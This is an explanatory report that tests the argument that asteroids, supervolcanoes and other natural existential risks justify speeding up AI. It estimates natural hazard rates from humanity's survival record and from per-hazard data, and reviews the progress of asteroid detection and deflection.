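# Do asteroids and other natural catastrophes give a reason to speed up AI?

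## The argument that natural catastrophes are a reason to hurry

Asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby exploding stars could kill every human being, and given enough time one of them probably will, unless people find a way to prevent it. Some technologists and commentators take this as a reason to develop artificial intelligence (AI) quickly. They argue that advanced AI could supply the science and engineering to protect humanity, so each year without it leaves people needlessly exposed. Critics answer that AI may itself cause a catastrophe, much sooner than any asteroid does. The dispute became public in 2023, when open letters called for a pause in AI development and warned of extinction from AI.

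Both sides are concerned with existential risk, meaning the chance that humans die out or that something else ruins their future just as thoroughly and for good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002), which classified dangers by how many people they affect and how severely, and reserved the term for those that are global and irreversible. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover from it. Most asteroid strikes would not qualify either. Below, "natural risk" means existential risk from events that people do not cause.

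### Who has made the argument

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, made the argument most directly in a mid-2023 social media post, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in his newsletter *AI #14* (2023). Ng listed three "existential risks to large parts of humanity": the next pandemic, massive depopulation through climate change, and "another asteroid". He wrote that AI would be a key part of the solution, so anyone who wants humanity to survive and thrive for the next 1,000 years should want to "make AI go faster, not slower". His wording is looser than Bostrom's definition, since a disaster that strikes large parts of humanity may well leave the rest able to rebuild.

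The economist Tyler Cowen made a more cautious case later that year, in a Bloomberg column reprinted by the Bangkok Post (2023). He treated AI as one danger among many, alongside supervolcanoes, asteroids and nuclear war, and judged it "more likely to lower than to raise net existential risks". He argued that humanity needs better science to limit the other dangers, and that strong AI is one way to get it. He called the default path without AI "hardly comforting", but conceded that there is no scientific way to measure whether AI raises or lowers the total risk. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, made a similar argument, according to the interview notes published as *The only defense against existential risk is AI* (2025). He granted that AI adds some chance of a machine out of control, but thought that it would reduce many other dangers, including asteroids that astronomers need to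 find and deal with, and that these reductions would clearly outweigh the added risk.

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist who works on machine consciousness, appealed to the long run more openly than any of them. In a 2025 talk quoted in Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach*, he said, "Over a long enough time span, it's certain something will lead to our extinction". He named supervolcanoes, climate change and humanity's failure to act in the interest of its survival, and said he was "much more afraid that we don't build AI than that we build it". A newsletter essay, *Existential Threats and Artificial Intelligence Solutions*, had already responded in a similar way to the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, arguing that not pursuing advanced AI carries greater existential risks than pursuing it. The dangers it lists include nuclear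 war, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and "various forms of cosmic doom".

Nearly all of these statements list natural dangers alongside human-made ones. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that maps disagreements about AI risk as chains of inference, found five speakers who hold that superintelligent AI would solve humanity's existential threats. The study names nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change as threats, but not asteroids. Arguments for speed based on nuclear war and on asteroids need separate treatment, because the yearly probabilities may be very different. Other defenses of speed do not rely on distant dangers at all. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, for example, is based on benefits to people alive today.

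### The four premises

None of these people lays the argument out in steps. Put together from what they say, and confined to natural dangers, it has four premises:

1. Natural events will eventually end humanity if nobody does anything about them.
2. Advanced AI would remove that danger.
3. The earlier advanced AI arrives, the fewer years humanity spends exposed.
4. The risk that humanity avoids in this way is greater than any risk that haste adds.

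The conclusion is that people should speed up AI.

Bach's remark about a long enough time span is a version of premise 1. The AI in premise 2 is usually superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes two ways it might help. It could develop technologies to protect against asteroids, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions, or it could make it possible to settle space, so that civilisation would survive if the Earth were destroyed. The essay makes both conditional on the superintelligence being aligned, that is, pursuing the goals people intended it to have. A superintelligence with other goals might be able to deflect asteroids but still not keep people safe.

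Speakers also differ on what "remove that danger" means. *Why They Disagree* records two who suggest that AI-led missions could place human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule, which would preserve something of humanity even if humanity on Earth ended. That may be worth having, but it would not satisfy premise 2, which as stated here requires humanity to survive.

Premise 3 almost follows from premise 2, but it also assumes that the protection comes soon after the AI. If superintelligence arrived in 2035 and a working planetary defence took another century to build, we would remain exposed until the defence was ready, though starting earlier would still end the exposure sooner.

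Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. Distinguishing two ways a danger can relate to time helps explain why.

### Dangers of staying and dangers of crossing

A state risk builds up for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition. A transition risk, or step risk, is one that humanity incurs once, by passing from one condition to another. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruism site EA Forum, credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and uses asteroids to illustrate state risk. If nobody can deflect them, the chance that an asteroid of a given size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen.

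Suppose a family lives on a flood plain. Each year there is some chance that a flood will drown them, so their total risk grows the longer they stay. This is a state risk. To reach safe ground, they must drive over a mountain pass, where they might go off the road. They face that danger only during the drive, so it is a transition risk. Waiting does not make the pass more dangerous, and it may make the drive safer if the snow is melting or the family is fitting better tyres.

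There is always some reason to end exposure to a state risk soon, though other considerations may outweigh it. With a transition risk, according to the EA Forum entry, there is no presumption for or against delay, and whether to postpone depends on the particulars. The entry describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk. Hurrying AI because of natural catastrophes therefore means accepting a transition risk early to shorten exposure to a state risk, and judging that tradeoff requires some idea of the size of each risk.

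The size of a state risk is its hazard rate: the probability per year that a background danger causes an existential catastrophe, given that humanity has survived so far. The usual symbol is δ. If δ is small and stays the same from year to year, humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − δ, and through t years with probability (1 − δ) multiplied by itself t times, which is very nearly e^(−δt). The probability of a catastrophe at some point within t years is what remains:

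P(t) = 1 − e^(−δt)

This example uses a hazard of one in a million per year, which is a round number for illustration and not an estimate of the true figure.

| Years of exposure | Probability of catastrophe at δ = 1 in 1,000,000 per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 5,000,000 | 99.3% |

Over a century, the chance of extinction is one in ten thousand. Over a million years it is more likely than not, and over five million it is almost certain. The hazard is the same in every row of the table, and the probability rises only because the exposure is longer. Over Ng's own horizon of 1,000 years, near the top of the table, humanity would have a 99.9% chance of surviving a hazard of this size.

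### The counterargument

Critics of the argument deny premise 4. They argue that AI is a larger and nearer danger than natural catastrophes, and that hurrying towards it adds more risk than it removes. They mostly don't dispute premise 1.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, replied to Ng's post by asking whether Ng would agree that the argument shouldn't convince somebody who had thought it through and put the chance of that outcome above 50%. Mowshowitz wrote that somebody who brings up pandemics or climate change may be doing the math and getting it wrong, but that bringing up asteroids "proves that the person is not doing math". He gave no figures there. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* does give some, and concludes that if natural events were the only other danger, a year's delay would reduce the risk from AI by far more than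 it increased natural risk.

The ranking behind this reply predates the present debate. In 2002 Bostrom listed ways humanity might come to a sudden end, roughly in order of how probable he thought they were. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth and asteroid or comet impact tenth, and he left out supervolcanoes, among other hazards, as too unlikely to wipe out humanity. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion.

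Ng rejects the ranking because he thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction. In his newsletter piece *Existential Risk?* (2023), he wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, and promised to talk to people who thought otherwise. By December he had done so and was no more persuaded. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* gives a sample calculation for the next 100 years. Ng put the chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000, the chance that other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that the rogue system acquires the means to kill everyone at less than 1 in 100. Multiplied together, these give a risk of less than 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of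 its assumptions debatable, but he believes the risk is "vanishingly small".

If the natural hazard is an illustrative one in a million per year, Ng's figure for a whole century of AI equals about five weeks of natural risk, and Yudkowsky's 50% equals about 690,000 years of it. Even if two people agree about the risk from every asteroid, the one who starts from Ng's figure will find premise 4 obvious and the one who starts from Yudkowsky's will find it absurd.

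The counterargument also has a gap. Premise 4 concerns the risk that *haste* adds, which could be small even if the total risk from AI is large. If the chance of disaster were 20% whether superintelligence came in ten years or in thirty, waiting would not reduce it, and the natural risk would keep accumulating in the meantime. So a critic needs to claim both that the risk from AI is substantial and that a slower approach would reduce it.

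### "At some time" and "sooner"

The argument tends to conflate the conclusion that humanity should build superintelligence at some time with the conclusion that it should do so sooner than it otherwise would, although the two need different support.

Premise 1, that extinction is nearly certain eventually, would be a weighty reason to build superintelligence at some point if nothing else could protect humanity, since remaining exposed forever means losing everything in the end. But premise 1 holds for any yearly hazard that stays above zero, however low. At one in a million per year, the cumulative chance of extinction reaches 63% after a million years; at one in a billion, it takes a billion years. Extinction is nearly certain eventually in both cases, yet a year of delay adds a thousand times more risk in the first than in the second. Premise 1 therefore gives almost no information about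 the risk of waiting another year, which depends on the yearly hazard. At one in a million, building superintelligence ten years sooner would spare humanity a natural risk of about one in 100,000.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists objections to slowing down, including the question of whether we are never to build powerful AI "and die when the Earth is eaten by the sun". That outcome is as certain as anything in the subject, but it is billions of years away and has no chance of happening this century. It therefore gives some reason not to forgo powerful AI forever, but no reason to avoid a twenty-year delay.

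Bach's sentence has the same ambiguity. Benzinga presents it as a warning about delay, but it compares building AI with not building it, so someone who favours a long delay could agree with it. Cowen's column doesn't call for speeding up either. He would not press the "stop" or "slow down" button, and he wants people to work on making AI safer. Only Ng explicitly says "faster".

Natural catastrophes would be a stronger reason to hurry if delays to AI tended to become permanent. If a moratorium could never be lifted, or if the knowledge and industry that AI requires were lost, AI would never be built, and the whole long-run danger from natural catastrophes would count against the delay. This is a better argument for speed than appealing to the long-run danger alone, but it depends on a forecast about institutions that the asteroid risk does not support.

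## How likely nature is to end humanity in a given year

Humans have survived the threat of asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars for as long as the species has existed. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that record to set an upper limit on the yearly probability that a natural catastrophe ends humanity. The record covers every natural danger, known or unknown. Adding up the known dangers one by one would leave out the undiscovered ones, and nobody knows how likely each known danger is to kill everyone.

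### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

The authors write the yearly probability of extinction from natural causes as μ, and assume that it stays the same from year to year. Fossil evidence on how long species last suggests that this is a fair approximation. The chance of surviving T years is then

(1 − μ)^T

Anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so a cautious round figure for T is 200,000.

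Humanity has survived for about 200,000 years. If nature had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.999 multiplied by itself 200,000 times, or roughly 1 in 10^87. That is too unlikely to believe, so the yearly risk must be lower. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving is about 1 in 1.6 million, which is still too small to take seriously. At 1 in 87,000 it is 10%, and events with a 10% chance happen often. This is why "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the yearly risk is "almost guaranteed" to be below 1 in 14,000, but only "likely" to be below 1 in 87,000.

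| Yearly risk μ | Chance of surviving 200,000 years | Chance of surviving 2 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 10^62 |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 870,000 | 79% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 82% | 14% |

The right-hand column covers the genus *Homo*, which includes *Homo erectus*, the Neanderthals and modern humans, and goes back about 2 million years. That record is ten times as long, so the 10% mark falls at a yearly risk ten times lower, 1 in 870,000. If we count instead from the Moroccan fossils, which are about 315,000 years old and may be less fully modern, the 10% mark is 1 in 137,000.

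The longer record could miss disasters that would have killed *Homo sapiens*, because the genus *Homo* survives as long as any one of its species does. A disease or a regional change in climate might kill one human species and spare another, but an asteroid large enough to darken the whole planet is much less likely to. The upper limit of 1 in 870,000 therefore fits the dangers discussed here fairly well.

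The 10% in the table is the chance that humanity would survive this long if the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000. The probability that the risk is that high also depends on what one believed beforehand. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) notes in a footnote that someone who started out strongly favouring high rates might still end up confident in a rate above the proposed ceiling.

These figures are also upper bounds, not estimates. Humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving 200,000 years at a yearly risk of 1 in a million, and a 99.98% chance at 1 in a billion, so our survival so far barely helps us tell which risk is closer to the truth. Treating 1 in 870,000 as the actual natural risk therefore probably makes the case for speeding up AI look stronger than it is.

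### Whether survivors can trust the record

Observers always find that their own species has survived so far, however dangerous their surroundings. If it takes 200,000 years to get from the first humans to people who can date fossils, then everyone who dates fossils will find at least 200,000 years of human survival, whatever the value of μ. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) raised this difficulty in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* against a similar argument about the long survival of life on Earth.

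*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the worry with a toy model, in which a catastrophe has probability P and humans have probability Q of surviving it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom later worked through a numerical version of this kind of model in a 2010 paper that Thomas criticises. Suppose that a supervolcano erupts in half of all periods, and that humans survive one eruption in ten. Out of 100 periods, 50 have no eruption, 5 have an eruption that humans survive, and 45 end in extinction. Survivors can look back only on the 55 periods without extinction, and 5 of those, or 1 in 11, had an eruption. The true frequency is 1 in 2, so the survivors' record seems to understate it by a factor of 5.5.

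Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested how much this effect could distort their own result. They added a second unknown to the model, the time it takes a human lineage to produce observers, meaning members who can collect reliable data on how long their species has lasted. Then they recalculated the ceilings using only lineages that live long enough to reach that point. Since nobody knows how observers come about, they tried four versions:

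- a single step that is equally likely at any time, such as a chance mutation that makes language possible;
- a single step that becomes likelier as time goes on, for instance because the population grows;
- several steps that have to happen in order;
- a fixed length of time, with no chance involved.

In the first version, the effect is small. Even if the expected time for observers to arise is billions of years, the strict ceiling only rises from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, and the looser one from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

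If human lineages typically died out after 1,000 years and observers took a million years to appear on average, almost every lineage would die out before producing observers. In the few that did produce them, observers would have appeared unusually early, typically after about 1,000 years, so they would look back on a short history. People who look back on 200,000 years therefore have good evidence that they don't live in such a dangerous world, even after allowing for the fact that they had to be survivors.

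The fixed-time version breaks the method. If observers always need exactly 195,000 years to appear, only the last 5,000 years of survival carry any information, and the record can no longer exclude a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000. The second and third versions have the same problem if their settings make early observers almost impossible. The paper argues that such settings are implausible. In its tests, a risk as high as its strict ceiling was compatible with the record only when the chance of observers appearing within the first 10,000 years was below one in a trillion. The paper also cites archaeological evidence. Modern human behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but there is evidence of artwork and advanced tools in parts of Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago. If some groups developed this behaviour more than 100,000 years before others,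 the timetable was not fixed.

As a further check, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues looked at species and disasters whose records depend little on whether humans are around to count them. The highest mammal extinction rate they found is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per year. The median human-like species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. Both findings imply yearly risks well below the ceilings of 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 87,000. The implied risks are similar to the tightest ceiling, 1 in 870,000, though they include slow extinctions from competition or gradual environmental change as well as sudden catastrophes.

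Thomas thinks the correction was never needed. He imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and whose existence doesn't depend on what happens here. She could have found that humanity had died out, but she finds that it has lasted 200,000 years and reasonably concludes that the extinction rate is low. Thomas argues that a human historian with the same facts about the Earth can draw the same conclusion, because being human rather than Martian adds no relevant evidence.

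Thomas traces the supposed bias to one step in the calculation. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors take it as given that humans survived long enough to become observers, and ask what the length of the record adds to that. But surviving that long is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes this evidence, the likelihood of each value of μ is the original one multiplied by the same constant, so the relative likelihood of high and low rates doesn't change. He answers the supervolcano example similarly. Survivors should expect to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but having survived so many periods also suggests that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel.

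The ceilings don't change if Thomas is right, and if he is wrong they change by less than a factor of two unless observers depend on a nearly fixed timetable. A factor of two matters very little when estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of millions.

### Whether a modern civilisation is easier to destroy

Humanity's survival so far only limits estimates of the risk from dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk since the Stone Age. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues that this condition often fails. He uses a standard rule for events that have never happened, dividing one by three times the number of years without extinction, and gets a yearly risk of about 2 in a million. But he objects that this estimate is based on people who lived very differently. Asteroid impacts and eruptions happen about as often as they ever did, but they now affect a population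 that depends on electricity, trade and industrial farming.

Solar storms are Baum's clearest example. A storm in 1859 disrupted telegraph systems, and estimates for storms of that size range from one every 100 years to one every 500. For nearly all of human history they would have done no harm. Today one could cause trillions of dollars of damage and take years to recover from. Small asteroids, another example, can explode with the force of a nuclear weapon, and Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 that prompted some military reaction. He worries that a government could mistake such an explosion for an attack and start a nuclear war. He also imagines a future population without subsistence farmers, which might starve after a disaster that its ancestors would have survived.

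It is hard to say how much this should raise the estimate, and Baum leaves the size of the risks to further research. He also accepts that some changes have made people safer. There are far more of us than in the Stone Age, spread over more of the planet, with technology that our ancestors lacked. It isn't clear that the risk of outright extinction has risen overall.

The objection is stronger for the collapse of civilisation. Civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old, and we can't tell from the survival of hunter-gatherers whether a global economy would recover from a worldwide famine. Since only a permanent collapse is an existential catastrophe, the yearly existential risk from collapse is the yearly chance of a disaster big enough to cause one, multiplied by the share of collapses that are permanent. Baum calls that share a major uncertainty. He reports that Bostrom and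 Ord expect survivors to recover fully in most cases, and that his own earlier work was less optimistic.

Large volcanic eruptions are one test of how much this could matter. One recent estimate is that an eruption of at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happens about once every 17,000 years. Suppose, very pessimistically, that every such eruption would bring down modern civilisation and that one collapse in ten would be permanent. The yearly risk of permanent collapse from these eruptions would then be about 1 in 170,000. If humanity never recovered from any of these collapses, the risk would be about 1 in 17,000, still slightly below the strict ceiling of 1 in 14,000.

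The risk from solar storms could be higher because they are more frequent. If they come every 150 years and one in a hundred permanently damages humanity's prospects, the risk is 1 in 15,000 per year. But a storm of comparable size struck in 1921, when much of the world was already industrial, and did no such damage. Baum himself says that existing studies don't suggest a storm would cause collapse.

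The yearly extinction risk from a natural event could be far above the ceiling only if human circumstances greatly increased it. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors calculate that for a natural disease to have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction, modern conditions such as air travel would need to have multiplied the earlier risk by a factor of 14 to 870, depending on the ceiling used. Most of such a risk would be human-made, as would most of the risk from a nuclear war that starts with a misread asteroid. Baum would agree with that much, since he suggests dropping the distinction between natural and human-made risks. His objection is a good reason to test the argument for speeding up AI with high hazard rates as well as low ones, but it doesn't show that the high ones are correct.

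### Impacts, eruptions and exploding stars

Estimating the risk from each hazard separately gives a second estimate that doesn't depend on how long humans have lasted. According to the figures that Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors collected, an asteroid at least 1 kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, and one at least 5 kilometres across about once in 6 million years. Size matters because an impact would kill people mainly by putting dust and sulphur compounds into the upper atmosphere, where they block sunlight and stop crops growing. Some researchers doubt that a 1-kilometre asteroid would cause even a global catastrophe.

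The asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago was about 10 kilometres across. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a University of Cambridge review of extinction risks, reports that experts disagree on whether some people would survive another like it. The review says astronomers have found about 95% of the asteroids larger than 1 kilometre, and it cites a resulting estimate of a 1 in 120,000 chance that one that size will hit in the coming century. The long-run average would suggest about 1 in 5,000. *Near Earth Asteroids* (Global Challenges Foundation, 2025) stresses that vast numbers of smaller asteroids are still unknown. These could destroy a city or a region, and perhaps set off a wider crisis, but they are too small to end the species directly.

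Estimates for supervolcanoes are much less settled. One estimate is an eruption of 1,000 cubic kilometres every 17,000 years, while an older one puts eruptions of that size more than a million years apart. It is also unclear how deadly they are. Mount Toba, in what is now Indonesia, erupted about 74,000 years ago in the largest eruption of the past 2 million years. Later evidence counts against some researchers' earlier view that it nearly wiped out humanity. People in South Africa thrived both before and after it, and most of our ape relatives show no sign of a population crash at the time. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that volcanologists doubt any single eruption could cause human extinction. A flood basalt, an outpouring of lava that goes on for hundreds of thousands of years, is a more plausible cause of extinction. Geologists think flood basalts played a significant part in three of the five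 great mass extinctions, but they occur only once every 20 to 30 million years.

A nearby supernova (the explosion of a star) or gamma-ray burst (an intense beam of radiation, probably also from a dying star) could strip away much of the ozone layer. Baum cites an estimate of 3 in a billion per year for an explosion that threatens the Earth, and ÓhÉigeartaigh gives one every 250 to 500 million years, or 2 to 4 in a billion per year. Humanity's survival record is most reliable for this risk because, in Baum's view, nothing about present-day civilisation would affect the outcome.

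If every one of the rarer events killed everybody, together they would carry a risk of extinction of about 1 in 5 million per year. Asteroids of 5 kilometres or more contribute 1 in 6 million, flood basalts about 1 in 32 million, supernovae 1 in 100 million and gamma-ray bursts 1 in 170 million, based on the frequencies in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. The total is well below the ceiling of 1 in 870,000, and accounting for asteroid surveys and possible survivors would lower it further. It leaves out supervolcanoes smaller than flood basalts, so any case for a noticeably higher natural risk has to rest mostly on those or on dangers that nobody has identified.

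Toby Ord, who co-wrote the survival-record paper, reached a similar view in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about 1 in 1,000,000 from asteroids and comets, and about 1 in 10,000 from all natural risks together. That averages to about 1 in 100 million per year for impacts and 1 in a million per year for all natural risks. Asteroids are the usual example in arguments for speeding up AI, but on his numbers asteroids and comets make up only about 1% of the natural risk. Nearly all of the rest comes from supervolcanoes. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, which lists facts from the book, puts the chance that a supervolcano causes a civilisation-threatening catastrophe in the next century at 100 times that of asteroids and comets combined.

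Ord intended these figures to be the right order of magnitude, and said each could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* says even that is too confident for such a subject, though it acknowledges that asteroids are among the risks with the best evidence. It also notes that Ord counts natural pandemics separately, because modern life has changed how diseases spread. He gives them another 1 in 10,000 per century, so including them would double the natural total to about 1 in 500,000 per year. ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise groups pandemics with human-linked threats. He concludes that the likelihood of human extinction from the remaining threats, such as impacts, eruptions and stellar explosions, is "extremely low".

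### Random hazards and fixed deadlines

As far as anyone can tell beforehand, an asteroid strike or eruption could come in almost any year, but astronomers can roughly predict when the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable. Baum puts the date about one billion years from now, while ÓhÉigeartaigh gives animal life several billion years. The disagreement makes no practical difference to the case for speeding up AI.

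Each year without protection from a random hazard adds about δ to the total risk. If the hazard instead has a deadline, a year of delay adds no risk as long as enough time remains to prepare. If the deadline is D years away and preparations take L years, people can wait D − L years before delay makes them any less safe. For example, if D is a billion and L is a million, which is a generous estimate, they can wait 999 million years.

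The family on the flood plain had a reason to leave soon, because a flood could come in any year. Suppose instead that the river never floods, but engineers plan to turn the valley into a reservoir in sixty years. The family will have to leave eventually, but that is no reason to drive over an icy pass tonight.

Averaging a deadline into a yearly hazard rate is misleading because all of the danger lies at the end. An extinction certain to happen in a billion years would average out to a yearly risk of 1 in a billion, or 1 in 10 million for a century's delay. Without the deadlines, only the random risks remain, so Joscha Bach's appeal to the long run loses much of its urgency.

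The next ice age is a vaguer deadline than the Sun's. Ice ages recur in cycles of around 100,000 years, and Baum cites projections that greenhouse gas emissions will postpone the next one by 30,000 to 500,000 years. A random hazard can also become a deadline once people know enough about it. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2400, people could plan around that date. The asteroid would be a much better reason to hurry than the Sun is, because the date would be close enough to make preparations urgent.

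For random hazards, the evidence supports a yearly rate of about 1 in a million or less. This report also considers three higher rates in case that is too low, either because there are unknown dangers or because Baum is right about how fragile modern civilisation is.

| Hazard rate δ, per year | Chance of catastrophe in a century | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Ord's estimate for all natural risks |
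| 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | Likely ceiling from 2 million years of the genus *Homo* |
| 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | Likely ceiling from 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* |
| 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 140 | Near-certain ceiling from 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* |

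## Whether advanced AI is needed against natural catastrophes

Premise 2 of the argument for haste is that advanced AI would remove the danger from nature. Its defenders expect superintelligence to find and deflect asteroids, protect people from the cold and famine that would follow a huge eruption or impact, and let people live on other worlds. A system far better at science than any human might well do all of this. But people are already working on these problems, and if telescopes and food stores would remove a danger without superintelligence, that danger is no reason to build it sooner.

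### How much credit AI should get

The credit due to earlier AI is the natural risk that remains after other measures, multiplied by the probability that AI removes it. If δ is the yearly hazard, m is the share of it that other measures remove, and a is the probability that AI removes the rest, then having AI one year sooner saves

δ × (1 − m) × a

Suppose a natural hazard has a probability of one in a million per year, other measures would halve it, and AI would remove 90% of what was left. Getting AI a year earlier would then reduce the risk by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 in a million, less than half the raw hazard.

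The value of m should be estimated for the year when AI would arrive. Suppose that superintelligence would otherwise start protecting people in 2045. If it comes a year early, it removes the exposure in 2044, so m should reflect how good telescopes and food plans will be by then. The value of a should assume that the AI has not itself caused a catastrophe, because that possibility is already counted under premise 4.

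### Finding asteroids

In the early 1990s, astronomers knew of about 100 of the estimated 2,000 asteroids at least 1 kilometre across whose orbits cross the Earth's. *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994) described a proposal called Spaceguard to find the others with six telescopes around the world. Its planners expected to find more than 95% within 30 years, for $300 million. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 discovered asteroids of that size and estimates that 50 remain, so about 95% have now been found. Part of the increase comes from a lower estimate of the total, but most comes from 30 years of searching.

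Searching for asteroids lowers the estimated risk even if nobody deflects anything. Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit, they can usually work out whether it could hit the Earth in the next century, and almost always it can't. The remaining risk comes mainly from the 5% they haven't found. The long-run risk is 1 in 5,000 per century, and 5% of that is 1 in 100,000, close to the published estimate of 1 in 120,000. The surveys showed that the danger was about 24 times smaller than people had reason to fear, which weakens the case for speeding up AI as much as if they had reduced the danger itself by that amount.

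Detection is much less complete for smaller asteroids. NASA has counted 11,373 larger than 140 metres, about 45% of the estimated total, with about 14,000 still to find. Kelly Fast, the agency's planetary defence officer, put the figure at about 40% at a scientific meeting reported by The Washington Times (2026). Asteroids around this size are too small to cause human extinction directly, but ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Baum would still treat anything above 100 metres as a possible cause of global catastrophe, because nobody knows how large an impact civilisation could withstand.

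NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find most of the rest. It will detect asteroids' heat, so it can find dark ones that reflect little sunlight. It will also search parts of the sky near the Sun, where telescopes on the ground have trouble looking. NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026) reports that the telescope's 6-metre sunshade reached the assembly site ahead of schedule in May 2026. The telescope will launch no earlier than September 2027, according to NASA (2026). The survey should take 10 to 12 years, so it could finish in the late 2030s.

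Engineers already knew how to build the telescope, and with more funding it could have flown sooner. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) explains that funding constraints forced NASA to replan the project in 2022. The replan raised its cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and moved the planned launch from 2026 to 2028, though the project has since recovered some of that time. Superintelligence might make such missions cheaper, but a government could also get this protection sooner by spending more on it.

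Machine learning already helps astronomers find asteroids. The Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey telescope in California, has used neural networks since 2019 to pick out the streaks that fast-moving asteroids leave in its images. This cut the daily work of checking candidates by hand from hours to minutes. Software like this does one narrow task, and astronomers could keep improving it during a long pause in work on superintelligence.

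The recent alert over asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres across, shows how the system works in practice. For a while, the asteroid seemed to have a real chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. The news reports collected in *Startvorbereitung von NEO Surveyor* (2025) give its probability of impact as 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and 0.36% three days later. Astronomers soon ruled out an impact altogether. The probability normally rises before it falls. Early observations leave a wide band of possible positions for the asteroid on the day it passes. As new observations narrow that band, the Earth takes up a larger share of it, until the band no longer includes the Earth.

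Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon until astronomers used the James Webb Space Telescope to find the faint object again in February 2026. They calculated that it will pass the Moon at a distance of more than 20,000 kilometres (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, 2026). The asteroid could have devastated a city but was far too small to threaten humanity. Astronomers would use the same methods to track a larger one.

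### Deflecting asteroids

On 26 September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one, Didymos. The impact shortened each orbit by 33 minutes, from 11 hours and 55 minutes. A European spacecraft, Hera, has since reached the pair. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) reports that Hera has photographed the crater and that researchers will spend six months studying the two asteroids. They need the mass of Dimorphos to work out how much momentum the crash transferred, and so how other asteroids might respond.

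A small push is enough to make an asteroid miss the Earth if the push comes early. If a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed by 2 centimetres per second, ten years later the asteroid will be about 6,300 kilometres from where it would have been, which is roughly the radius of the Earth. With a century's warning, a change of 2 millimetres per second would be enough. This rough calculation ignores orbital effects, which usually make the shift larger.

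Larger asteroids are harder to deflect. A 1-kilometre asteroid has about 300 times the mass of Dimorphos, and a 10-kilometre one about 300,000 times, so a spacecraft like DART would barely affect them. The usual proposal for large asteroids is to set off nuclear weapons nearby. Sagan and Ostro thought this would take at least several explosions, with careful measurements after each one, because a single hard push could break the asteroid apart. Nobody has tested this method on an asteroid, and no spacecraft for either method is on standby. So people have shown that deflection can work, but they do not yet have a defence against the asteroids that could end humanity.

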